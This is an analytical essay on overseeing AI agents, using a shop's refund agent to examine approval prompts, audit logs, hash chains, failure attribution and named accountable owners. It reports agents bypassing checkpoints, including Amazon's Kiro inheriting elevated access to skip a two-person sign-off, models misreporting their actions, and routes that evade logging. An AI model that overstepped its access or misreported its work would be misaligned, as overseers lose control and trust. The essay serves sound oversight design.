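Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The extra gain from arranging those facts around the consequence could be due to chance. Even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The test conditions were also favourable, because half the requests were unsafe, which is rare in real use. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take almost an hour.

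Designers have also tried cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can continue. A typical one makes people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that such interruptions reduce automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three versions failed.

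Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the idea on AI-written plans, which are closer to what an agent's user reviews. They asked some of their 214 participants to identify a plan's hidden assumptions and others to consider what would happen if a step changed. The first group accepted fewer faulty outputs than the second, but neither differed significantly from people who answered no questions, and after a statistical adjustment for individual differences, the first group was the least accurate. Participants who got both kinds of question found them the most helpful but did not judge the outputs measurably better.

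### Where to put approval points

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the placement of checks as a scheduling problem. Checking every step wastes the user's time, but if the user checks only at the end, one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Their model estimates how long a person needs to confirm a step, find an error, correct it and redo the later work, and spaces the checks to minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these spaced checks to a single review at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time.

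In the model, users can repair a mistake by redoing the work. That is true of a draft or a spreadsheet, but the shop cannot repair a payment to a thief that way. A person has to check an action that is hard to reverse immediately before it happens, even if a schedule based on time alone would put the check elsewhere. For most other work, it is better to ask users to approve the plan than each command. Users already push back on plans, and reviewing a plan also lets them state the limits that Yang and colleagues found missing.

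At the shop, ordinary refunds that satisfy the five rules could go through without a prompt. An employee would review only the cases the rules handle badly, such as the toaster, and would see the date of the complaint and the customer's photograph. This would not catch the false kettle claim, because an employee could not detect it any better than the harness can.

An approval step also has to be hard to bypass. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 documented incidents and found that an agent may skip a checkpoint or inherit the authority of the person it was meant to involve. They describe how Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug in December 2025, inherited an engineer's elevated access. This let it bypass the two-person sign-off for production changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Tying the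 sign-off to the operation itself, regardless of whose credentials the agent used, would have prevented this bypass.

Some users watch the agent instead of approving each action. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. Watching works only if the user has time to notice a problem, and the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds, left little time for that.

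### What an approver can fairly answer for

After 50 prompts, about 95% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. When nearly everyone in the same position makes the same choice, one person's carelessness explains little. If an approved action goes wrong, whoever decided to show so many prompts should therefore answer for it more than the person who clicked "allow". Wang and colleagues similarly argue that whoever configured the deployment is partly responsible when a failure comes from limits on what a person could see, stop or undo.

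Approvers still bear some responsibility, since a prompt that nobody has to take seriously only delays the action. How much they should answer for depends on what they could have known and whether they could realistically have refused. In the invoice case, an approver who saw only the file name and the approved recipient had no reason to object, while one who had the user's restriction and the full log did, though it may have been hard to spot. A developer who turns off all the checks has made a more deliberate choice than either approver, even if the alternative was hundreds of prompts.

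Past approvals are also poor evidence of what a person wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If the shop's employee has approved forty refunds in a row, the harness should not infer that the forty-first needs no review.

The employee who approves the false kettle claim after reading everything on the screen should not have to answer for a lie they could not have detected from it. It is fair to ask the manager who chose what the screen shows, and how many refunds an employee must review in an hour, to defend those choices. But if the screen shows a warning that the money is going to a different card from the one used to pay, and the employee approves the refund anyway, the employee should also have to explain that decision.

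## What can records of an agent's actions show, and what do they leave out?

If an employee approves a refund despite a warning about the card, a manager who asks why will first need to know that the warning was on the screen. If the log contains only "refund approved", the manager can't learn this from it. People have to decide before the refund which details to keep, and read them afterwards.

### One refund, one log entry

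Shah and Kathrotia propose a common format for a harness's records. It covers who acted, on what authority, what information went in and which checks ran. In that style, an entry for the $45 kettle refund might look like this:

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 4,812; 14 March, 10:32:07, by the harness's clock | When did this happen, and in what order? |
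| Requester | Customer 2093, logged in on the shop's website | Who asked? |
| Agent | Refund agent, version 12; run 771, step 4 | Which agent acted? |
| Authority | Refund-only credential; no employee approval needed | What permitted the action? |
| Policy | Refund policy, version 7; all five rules passed | Which rules applied, and what did they decide? |
| Inputs | Links to the customer's message and the order record | What information did the agent have? |
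| Action | Refund $45 to the original card | What did the agent try to do? |
| Result | Payment service accepted; confirmation number 88310 | What happened? |
| Previous hash | 9f3c… | Has anyone altered the log since? |

Some of these fields matter only when something goes wrong. If the shop later extends its 30-day limit to 45 days, a reviewer looking at an older refusal needs to know which version of the rule was in force. Each approval needs a count of its uses as well as an identifying number. Shah and Kathrotia cite work showing that an agent that retries a task, or resumes after a crash, can use one approval several times, so without the count a duplicate refund could look authorised.

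The harness should also log the calls it blocks. The entry for the blocked toaster refund would include rule 5, the delivery date and a link to a message showing that the customer had complained in time. A reviewer could then see why the shop refused a refund it owed.

Ordinary traces of an agent's actions often lack the details needed to check whether it followed the rules. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, researchers replayed existing traces through an automatic rule checker. The traces rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the checker flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

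### The agent's own account, and shared credentials

An agent can also explain its own actions, usually with confidence. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, argues that such an explanation is of very little use in a dispute, where people first ask who authorised the transaction and within what limits. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they have the harness write each record to a store that the agent cannot modify.

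The agent's account can still be a useful lead. If the agent writes that it refused the toaster refund because the order was too old, a reviewer can check that against the result for rule 5. But no field in the log can confirm or refute a claim that the agent found a customer's story convincing. The log contains the model's inputs and outputs, which are often not enough to establish why the model chose one action over another.

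Records can also fail to show who acted when an agent shares credentials with people. If the refund agent and three employees all use one login for the payment service, the service's records will list every refund under the same name. The harness's log identifies the agent for calls that passed through the harness, but the login alone cannot show whether the agent or an employee made an unexplained refund. An agent that borrows an engineer's access, as Amazon's Kiro did, may likewise appear in another system's records as the engineer. Giving each agent its own credential is an easy fix inside one company, but it does not help a company trace an unknown outside agent to its operator.

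### Hash chains

A log is poor evidence if the people it might embarrass can quietly edit it. Engineers address this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Even a tiny change to the text produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

h_i = H(r_i, h_(i−1))

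Here r_i is the i-th record, H is the hash function and h_i is the resulting hash. Suppose someone changes entry 100 from a $450 refund to a $45 one. Anyone who recomputes h_100 will get a different hash from the stored one. The person who changed the entry could also replace h_100, but then h_101 would no longer match, and so on to the end of the log.

A person who controls the whole log can recompute all the later hashes. The shop therefore has to keep a recent hash somewhere that person cannot reach, for example by sending one to its auditor every night. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes this limit for PunkGo, a system that records agents' actions on personal computers. Someone with full administrative control of the machine can stop the recorder, edit the stored data and rebuild the log.

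PunkGo uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, then pairs the results, and so on until a single hash covers the whole log. This makes it much quicker to prove that one entry belongs to the log. With a simple chain, the work grows in proportion to the number of entries. In Zhang's tree of 10,000 entries, the proof is only 448 bytes. The shop could use such a proof to show a customer the record of her own refund without revealing anybody else's.

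Neither structure ensures that an entry is accurate. If the harness records a $45 refund when the payment service sent $450, the chain preserves the error. If a call bypasses the harness, the log has no entry for it, and every hash still matches. Someone can also delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid, and the deletion won't show unless an outsider holds a hash from one of the deleted entries. Shah and Kathrotia concede that their design does not stop an attacker from steering an agent onto an unlogged route.

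### The two-way check

To find missing and false entries, the shop has to compare its log with something outside it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) defines a check for both. The checker compares the state of the affected system before and after a run and lists every change that occurred. It then lists every record of an action that the harness approved and marked as successfully executed. The log passes only if the two lists match, item for item, on the operation and what it affected.

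At the shop, the payment service's statement can supply the list of changes. A refund that appears on the statement but not in the log bypassed the harness. If a refund appears only in the log, either the entry is false or the payment failed and nobody recorded the failure. If the harness approved a refund to one card and the money went to another, each list will contain a refund that the other lacks.

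Metere tested the check on 27,000 simulated runs and planted one of these faults in four-fifths of them. The check caught every fault and raised no false alarms. The planted faults were exactly the kinds that the definition rules out, so the result confirms only that the software implements the definition. It doesn't show how often such faults occur in practice.

Metere acknowledges that the check also misses some serious failures. It compares operations and targets but not content, so a $450 refund to the right card would match an approval for $45. The shop can fix that by comparing amounts too. The shop has no similar fix for an agent that reads customers' addresses and leaks them through an unmonitored channel, because reading changes nothing. The false kettle claim also passes, because the shop approved the refund and the money went to the right card.

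A comparison between an agent's log and a second source is only as reliable as that source. A payment provider, for example, keeps its own accounts, which the agent cannot edit. But if a company's only list of changes comes from the agent's harness, the company has nothing to check the log against.

### What an auditor needs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict.

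| Condition | What the auditor must be able to establish | How a refund log might fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | The log lists a refund call but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context, including retries, blocks and approvals | It omits two blocked attempts before the successful one |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with a stated policy | It omits the delivery date, so nobody can check the 30-day rule |
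| Responsibility attribution | The chain from the user through agents and tools to the action | It names the payment tool but not the agent that called it |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone has altered the record | Staff can edit entries without leaving a sign |

Policy checkability has three possible outcomes: the action complied, it broke the policy, or the record is insufficient to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, no amount of other logging will make the rule checkable. For example, a shop could store every word its agent wrote and still be unable to check the 30-day rule because one date is missing.

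Nian and colleagues' measurements are less conclusive than their framework. They scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Most concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They infer that projects with such basic gaps are unlikely to keep trustworthy records, which is plausible, although an insecure tool can still have a thorough log.

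In one test, a single checkpoint both restricted and recorded an agent's actions with little delay. Inspecting each tool call and writing a signed, hash-chained record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes a second or more to respond. The checkpoint blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

Nian and colleagues also tried to identify which agent wrote each part of a text when the logs were gone. Their method hides a statistical signal in each agent's words as the agent generates them. It assigned 82–87% of the text to the right agent in the main tests, but agent-level attribution was only 22–24% in a test that removed all the agents' identifiers. Other methods reached at most about 4% in that test. The method works only if somebody installed the signal beforehand, and it cannot show whether an action complied with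 a policy. All three sets of measurements rely on the team's own tools, and the team has not yet fully audited a deployed system.

Under Bovens's definition, an agent system can be accountable without being auditable, although *Auditable Agents* claims that none can. A customer with a bank statement can show that a refund never arrived, and a court can make the shop answer for it even if the shop kept no log. But without a log, the shop can't explain what happened during the run and probably can't defend itself.

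### Finding the step that caused a failure

Even with a complete trace, a reader can be unsure where a long run went wrong. Researchers study this by giving people or models the trace of a failed run and asking them to find the earliest step whose error caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines two scores for runs with several agents. Step accuracy accepts only the exact step, while agent accuracy accepts any step by the right agent, which is easier to identify because one agent may act many times.

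*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, on which the best method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases and the responsible step in only 14.2%. Methods have since improved. In *SIRCA* (2026), Jiang, Lin and colleagues identified the exact step in 44.4% of the benchmark's 126 shorter runs. On its 58 longer runs, accuracy ranged from 22% to 31% depending on the model used to read them, and more capable models were not clearly better.

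A shortlist of steps that may have caused a failure is more useful than a single answer. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rank the steps of a failed run. On 126 Who&When failures, it ranked the step that caused the failure first in 37.5% of cases and in the top three in 77.8%. These runs averaged about nine steps, so random guesses would have scored about 12% and 35%. A person who reads only the top three steps saves some time but will still miss the cause in more than a fifth of cases.

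Results on artificial failures can be misleading. Duan and colleagues' method found 90.9% of errors that researchers had planted, but only 27.1% of errors in a set of naturally occurring failures. This is a reason to discount a result from Shah and Kathrotia, who located the faulty step in 98.3% of 120 runs using their full records, compared with 10.8–16.7% using ordinary logs. They had planted the faults and designed the records to expose faults of those kinds. Still, they tested the full records and the ordinary logs on the same runs, so the better records did help. Accuracy fell to 48.3% when they removed the links in the full records that show where each piece of information came from.

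People also find the task hard. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators independently examined 1,373 steps from 50 failed runs and agreed only moderately on which steps contained errors, scoring 0.538 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The steps people mark as mistakes may not be what caused the failure. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took 47 failed runs by coding agents and restarted the agent many times from points along each run to see how its chance of success changed. They counted the step with the largest drop as the decisive one. Four OpenAI models then read the records of the runs and looked for the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step, and at about two-thirds of the steps they marked, the agent's chance of success did not fall. A person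 with a software engineering background read 30 of the failed runs and picked the decisive step in two.

This is a strict test, because in many runs the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, with no single decisive one. The readers also saw only the text, while Shen and colleagues could rerun the agent thousands of times. But most reviewers have only the text too. A model's reading of a trace can suggest where an engineer should look first, but it is far too unreliable to decide whom to blame. The step that ruined a run also may not be anyone's fault, if the agent was following a badly written policy.

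### Samples, alerts and complaints

Few organisations can read every entry, so they need a way to choose which ones to check. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, describes two ways the US Congress supervises government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups raise the alarm when an agency harms them. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to prefer alarms, because patrols spend time on decisions that trouble nobody and still miss violations outside the sample.

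The weakness of patrols is easy to calculate. Suppose the shop reviews a random 2% of its agent's actions. Each bad action has a 98% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one of n bad actions is

1 − 0.98^n

The shop is more likely than not to have sampled at least one bad refund only after making 35 of them, when the chance rises from 49.7% to 50.7%. If each is a false $45 kettle claim, the shop has lost $1,575 by then. A 95% chance would take 149 bad refunds.

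These figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad refund they review. If they recognise only half, the number needed for a better-than-even chance of detection rises from 35 to 69. A false kettle claim looks just like an honest one, so the real number could be much higher. The shop could catch more bad refunds by sampling large refunds more often, or by asking some customers to return the goods.

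Alerts avoid the sampling problem because a program checks every entry. As with patrols, the organisation does the looking, but alerts find only what somebody thought to specify. An alert for more than three refunds to one customer in a month would miss a fraudster who used twenty accounts. Alerts also depend on what the log contains. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests with planted faults, checks on a standard tracing format caught 23.3% of violations and flagged 35% of harmless runs. Checks on their full records caught 98.3% of violations and flagged no harmless runs.

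Complaints don't depend on such foresight. The customer whose toaster refund the harness blocked knows that something is wrong, has a reason to say so, and can supply the missing date. One complaint may be enough to expose the fault in rule 5. But customers rarely complain about receiving money they weren't owed, and those whose addresses have leaked may never find out. Complaints therefore help the shop find wrongly refused refunds, but it needs alerts and samples to find wrongly paid ones.

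A complaint usually describes a symptom, so someone still has to trace the cause. Jiang and colleagues developed a method for doing this that starts from the user's complaint. On 50 runs from telecoms work in which users had complained, it found at least one true cause in 47.3% of cases, but only about a fifth of the steps it flagged were true causes.

### Storage, privacy and surveillance

Text records take up little space. At the 512 bytes per event that Shah and Kathrotia take as typical, a run with a thousand events produces about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day produce about half a terabyte. Storing the full messages and documents takes more. A thousand screenshots from an agent that operates a browser or desktop take up hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes.

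At most scales, reading records costs more than storing them. If the shop makes 10,000 refunds a month and an employee spends five minutes on each refund in a 2% sample, the review takes nearly 17 hours a month. Neely argues that an agent that books meetings or drafts summaries needs only a chat log, and that detailed records become worthwhile once an agent spends money, makes commitments for the business or advises customers. That is a sensible starting point, but an agent that only reads confidential files can also do harm, and some laws require logs.

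Detailed logs also create a privacy risk. A record detailed enough to reconstruct a refund contains the customer's name, purchases and messages, and anyone who breaks into the log gets all of it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with data-minimisation rules such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They list possible remedies, including redaction and selective recording, but do not establish which would leave the record good enough for an audit.

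Shah and Kathrotia partly address this problem with a main log that holds identifiers and hashes made with a secret key, and a separate store for the full text that is encrypted or open to only a few people. A shop that must delete a customer's data can then erase the message from the separate store and leave its hash in the chain, so the rest of the log can still be verified. But a reviewer who later needs to know what the customer wrote will find only the hash. Screenshots are harder to protect, because an auditor needs the image itself, and it may show personal details unrelated to the task.

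These logs also record what employees do. To judge whether an approval was careful, a reviewer would want to know what the screen showed and how long the employee looked at it. Those details could clear an employee of blame if their manager allowed only eight seconds per refund, but the manager could also use them to rank staff by speed, which would encourage the hurried approvals the log is meant to expose. For coding agents, the log may include everything a developer typed, including questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. A company can reduce these risks by limiting who may open individual records and for what purpose, and by telling staff what it stores. Otherwise, employees have a good reason to work outside the logged systems.

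### The case for records, and the reply

The best argument for records is that they can reveal problems nobody foresaw. Rule 5 failed because whoever wrote it did not imagine the toaster customer. Detecting that failure required only a log of the rule's result and a link to the customer's messages, which a careful engineer would store for other reasons. The engineer still has to choose the fields beforehand, but deciding that dates and messages may matter later is much easier than predicting every way a rule might go wrong.

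People can also use records to correct the other mechanisms. Without records, the shop would have trouble telling whether its $100 cap mostly stops fraudsters or honest customers with expensive appliances.

A log entry comes after the action, so records do little about a single irreversible act except help prevent another like it. Even a perfect trace of the PocketOS deletion would not have restored the database. Records are more useful for limiting harm that builds up gradually. For example, an alert after the second false kettle claim can prevent the next eighteen.

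Records are also useful only if somebody reads them, and people to read them are scarcer than the records. A harness can write a signed entry in a few milliseconds, while the best methods still fail to find the cause of most long failed runs. An organisation with money for more logging or more review should first check that its log has the fields its own policies depend on. Once it does, the money is better spent on people with time to read the entries and permission to act on what they find.

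## What changes when a named person is responsible?

Someone at the shop has to read the refund log, decide whether the 30-day rule is fair, and change it if it isn't. If nobody has that job, the log can fill up with wrongly refused refunds while the rule stays the same. Naming an owner gives the job to one person. But companies use "owner" for several people with very different powers, so it matters which of them they name.

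### Who counts as the owner?

| Role | At the shop | What they control | What they can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The engineer who sets up and runs the refund agent | Tools, credentials and software versions | Whether the agent's access matched its task |
| Business owner | The head of customer service | The refund policy and whether the agent keeps running | Whether the policy made sense and anyone checked the results |
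| Approver | The employee who reviews unusual refunds | One decision at a time | What they did with the information on the screen |
| Senior executive | The chief operating officer | Budgets, staffing and who holds the other roles | Whether the business owner had the means to do the job |
| Legally liable company | The shop | All of this, through its staff | Paying what it owes the customer |

One person can hold several of these roles. Someone who runs an agent from home is both its operator and its owner, and is probably the person an injured party would sue. In a company the roles are usually separate, and a register of agents can easily list the wrong person. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten people who work on AI governance in large companies and report that agents usually run with the permissions of the employee who created them. The creator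 is then the obvious person to list in the register. At the shop, the engineer would then have to answer for a refund policy that only the head of customer service can change.

A company is still responsible even when it names an individual. A customer with a valid $60 claim needs the shop to pay, regardless of which employee, if any, was careless.

### How naming an owner could help

The simplest argument is that people take more care when they expect to answer for the result. After the 2008 financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Bank of England's banking regulator, the PRA, quotes the commission's view that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere" in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). At the shop, a head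 of customer service who expects questions about the refund cap has a reason to test it before launch.

Naming an owner also settles who may stop the agent. An employee who notices a run of strange refunds on a Saturday night may hesitate to switch the agent off if she isn't sure she is allowed to, because doing so would hold up honest customers too. Some of the people Elsayed and Jones interviewed feared that an agent could keep giving itself tasks with no clear owner to shut it down.

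When a named person is responsible, people harmed by an agent's decision have someone to contact. The customer with the refused toaster refund needs to reach a person who can look at the complaint date and correct the decision. The shop can publish an office address and keep the owner's name internal to protect the owner from harassment. This works for the customer as long as the office can get the refund paid.

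Finally, having a named owner can keep an agent from staying active after it is no longer needed. If the shop creates an agent for a Christmas promotion and forgets about it, the agent may still hold a working credential in March. A register can prevent this by giving each agent an owner and an expiry date, so the credential lapses unless the owner renews it. When an owner leaves the company, somebody else has to take over the agent or shut it down.

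Nearly everyone Elsayed and Jones interviewed thought a register had to come first and described companies with thousands of agents and no one clearly accountable for them. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance services, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But the scale of the problem is plausible. *Who Governs the Machine?* cites estimates that machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1, though that figure includes login tokens and ordinary automated accounts as well as agents.

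### What an owner needs

An owner needs information about what the agent does, including when it wrongly does nothing. The head of customer service needs to see complaints, blocked calls and a sample of ordinary refunds, as well as a monthly total of refunds. She also needs someone to explain any technical entries she can't interpret.

The named person also needs time to review her agents. A manager who spends 15 minutes a month on each of her 200 agents needs 50 hours a month, more than a full working week. If she has only five hours a month, the company should give her fewer agents or accept that she will review only the riskiest ones.

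The named person needs authority over what she answers for. If finance sets the refund cap and engineering controls the agent's credential, she can explain a bad refund but can't prevent the next one. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites work by Romanchuk and Bondar on a "responsibility vacuum", in which a decision is made but nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. A company can create one by giving authority to an executive who never sees the agent's work, while the engineer who understands that work can't overrule anyone.

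A stop control has to stop the harm as well as the agent. Closing the agent's program may leave refunds waiting in a queue, or leave other copies of the agent running. Revoking its credential at the payment service is more reliable. The owner should test this before launch, decide what happens to half-finished refunds, and appoint a deputy for nights and holidays. Even with these preparations, a stop control would come too late for something as quick as the PocketOS deletion.

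The owner must also face consequences for doing the job badly. They don't have to be severe, and losing permission to launch new agents might be enough. But her incentives must also encourage her to do the job well. If her bonus depends on the money the agent saves and nobody asks about wrongly refused refunds, naming her as owner may make those refusals more likely.

### Can anyone fairly answer for an agent?

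Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), pointing out that a program may include parts that none of its developers wrote. She described three further barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. All of these apply to agents. The head of customer service did not train the model or build the harness, so making her answer for what the agent does may seem arbitrary.

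The best reply is that an owner has a duty to answer for the agent even when she did not cause what went wrong. She can explain why the shop chose this agent and what she did to check it, and a forum can then question the supplier about the harness. This works less well when the harm arises between organisations and no owner can see what happened in the other one. *Who Governs the Machine?* warns that agents increasingly pass tasks and credentials to other agents, and that companies rarely state who is accountable for what happens along the chain.

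Andreas Matthias raised a different objection in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally think it fair to blame someone only if that person could have known what would happen and had some control over it. The operator of a system that learns can't fully predict its behaviour, so it may be unfair to blame the operator for a particular act, and the machine can't bear the blame either. Giessler's *AI Agents & Autonomous Action* (2026) summarises a related idea from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, "responsibility evaporation", in which developer, operator and user each have some responsibility but none has enough for it to have any effect.

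However, an owner doesn't need to predict the particular act. The head of customer service can know that the agent will get some refunds wrong without knowing which ones, and she can decide whether to launch it, with what cap and with how much review. She can fairly answer for those choices. Matthias's argument is therefore much stronger against blame than against ownership. If the agent causes a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect, blaming her would be unfair, but the shop can still owe compensation and she can still have a duty to find out what happened.

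Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone" is the most practical of these objections. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to a complex automated system can similarly take the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even with little control over the system. An approver who has seen fifty prompts in an hour is an obvious candidate for this kind of blame. A company could also create a crumple zone on purpose by naming a junior employee as the owner of every agent.

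The remedy is to choose owners by how much control they have over the agent rather than how closely they work with it. Before naming someone, the shop can ask what that person could have changed about the last three failures. An approver could perhaps have refused one refund, while the head of customer service could have rewritten the rule behind all three. But a company that writes its own register chooses who will be held responsible, and it may prefer someone junior. British financial regulators have dealt with this by putting senior people on the register and vetting them.

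### The UK regime for senior bankers

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in March 2016 for banks and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to keep the part of the business it covers under control. Firms themselves certify a larger group of less senior staff each year. Two regulators run the regime: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and markets.

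The case of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, shows how the regime works when technology fails. In April 2018, TSB moved its services for about 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and mobile banking failed. The problems affected all 550 branches, and some lasted for months. SABIS, a company in the same group as TSB, had built the platform with subcontractors.

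According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca was responsible for the relationship with SABIS and was the named owner of the risk that the move would disrupt services. Just over two weeks before the move, SABIS said in a letter that it was confident the platform would be ready. Parts of the letter were expectations rather than facts, some tests were unfinished, and the subcontractors had attached caveats to their own assurances. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had questioned those assurances, but he told colleagues that TSB could rely on the letter. He also failed to make TSB formally reassess SABIS after problems with earlier, smaller launches.

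The PRA fined Abarca £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled early. It had already fined TSB £27 million, reduced to £18.9 million by a similar discount. Many people contributed to the failure, and another senior manager shared responsibility for TSB's compliance with the outsourcing rules, but the PRA judged Abarca on what he personally did about SABIS. Judging him this way is a good answer to the problem of many hands. But the fine came almost five years after the failure, so it did nothing for customers who couldn't reach their accounts.

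A company that buys an agent is in a similar position to TSB. Its supplier may offer a letter or test results as evidence that the agent is safe. The named owner needs to ask which tests are complete, whether they resemble the way the company will use the agent, and what happened in the pilot.

### Has the regime changed behaviour?

The PRA's 2020 evaluation was positive. In its survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had meaningfully improved behaviour. About 70% of the PRA's own supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. But the PRA acknowledged that a regulator should be cautious about what regulated firms tell it. Reid also objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than a tenth of the firms concerned.

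A separate survey is somewhat more useful because the Banking Standards Board asked bank employees about their leaders. In 2016, 58% agreed that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and by 2019 this had risen to 66%. The rise fits the regime's aims, but the mix of employees surveyed changed over time and there was no comparison group of banks outside the regime, so other changes in the industry could explain it.

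There is less evidence of actual consequences. Firms must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, at a time when its rules covered about 7,850 senior management positions. Firms cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA's pay rules already required such cuts, and it could not tell whether the regime had increased them.

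Regulators have rarely punished senior managers either. According to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*, the only one punished in those seven years was Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, whom the two regulators fined in 2018. The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom-of-information request, lists two penalties or public censures of senior managers since January 2022 and 28 cases that closed without formal action. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) calculated that 93% of these cases had ended without action, while the FCA's chief executive wanted only a third to end that way. More recent figures from Linklaters show that the FCA acted in 56% of the cases it closed in 2025/26, but they cover all its enforcement work, not only cases about senior managers.

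Few penalties could mean that the regime deters misconduct, that regulators investigate weak cases, or that personal fault is hard to prove. The FCA's chair gave some support to the second explanation when he admitted that the regulator used to investigate almost every case. The PRA says it uses the regime mainly in day-to-day supervision, for example by asking which senior manager will fix a problem, and this could improve behaviour without any fines. None of these sources measures whether the regime reduced failures or losses to customers, which is what a company would most want to know before copying it.

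In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government concludes that several legal requirements did not improve governance or conduct. Some firms were assessing thousands of staff every year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. The government plans to remove certification from the statute, leave the regulators to design a lighter replacement, and keep the regime's central idea of holding senior managers individually accountable. Many of the 58 responses came from firms that bear the costs, so their complaints are not neutral evidence. Still, certification could easily become a formality at a company that asks managers to re-certify thousands of agents each year.

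### Judging decisions or results

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that telling people they will have to justify themselves does not reliably improve their judgement. People tend to defend a decision if they learn this after making it, and to agree with their audience if they know what it wants to hear. Accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people know before they decide that a well-informed audience, whose views they don't know, will ask how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out.

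In one experiment covered by the review, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw asked people who had already put money into a failing product whether to invest more. Those who expected others to judge their decision process put less into it than those who expected others to judge the results. A bad result gives people a reason to keep hoping that the next investment will make up for the first.

An owner who answers only for the refund agent's results could fall into the same trap. If the launch goes badly, she may keep the agent running in the hope that the savings will eventually justify it. The chief operating officer would do better to tell her before launch that he will ask what she tested, which complaints she read and what would have made her stop. The banking rule about reasonable steps also concerns what the manager did, and not every failure is a breach.

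Most of the experiments behind this advice used short, low-stakes tasks, often with students, whereas an owner's job lasts for months. Judging an owner only on her process can also turn into checking that she filled in the right forms. The shop should therefore use results to decide which decisions to examine, then judge the owner on what she knew and did at the time.

### How far finance carries over to agents

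The banking regime carries over best to large companies whose agents do a few important jobs. Like banks, these companies have identifiable executives, depend on outside suppliers and can write down who is responsible for what. The regime already applies in finance. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers firms and technology providers that want to offer agents in financial services, and Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA worries most about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investments.

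It is less clear how much checking a senior manager must do before relying on an agent. Linklaters reports that in January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the FCA for practical guidance on individual accountability for AI by the end of the year. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complained that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. His article appeared a few days before the FCA's page on agents.

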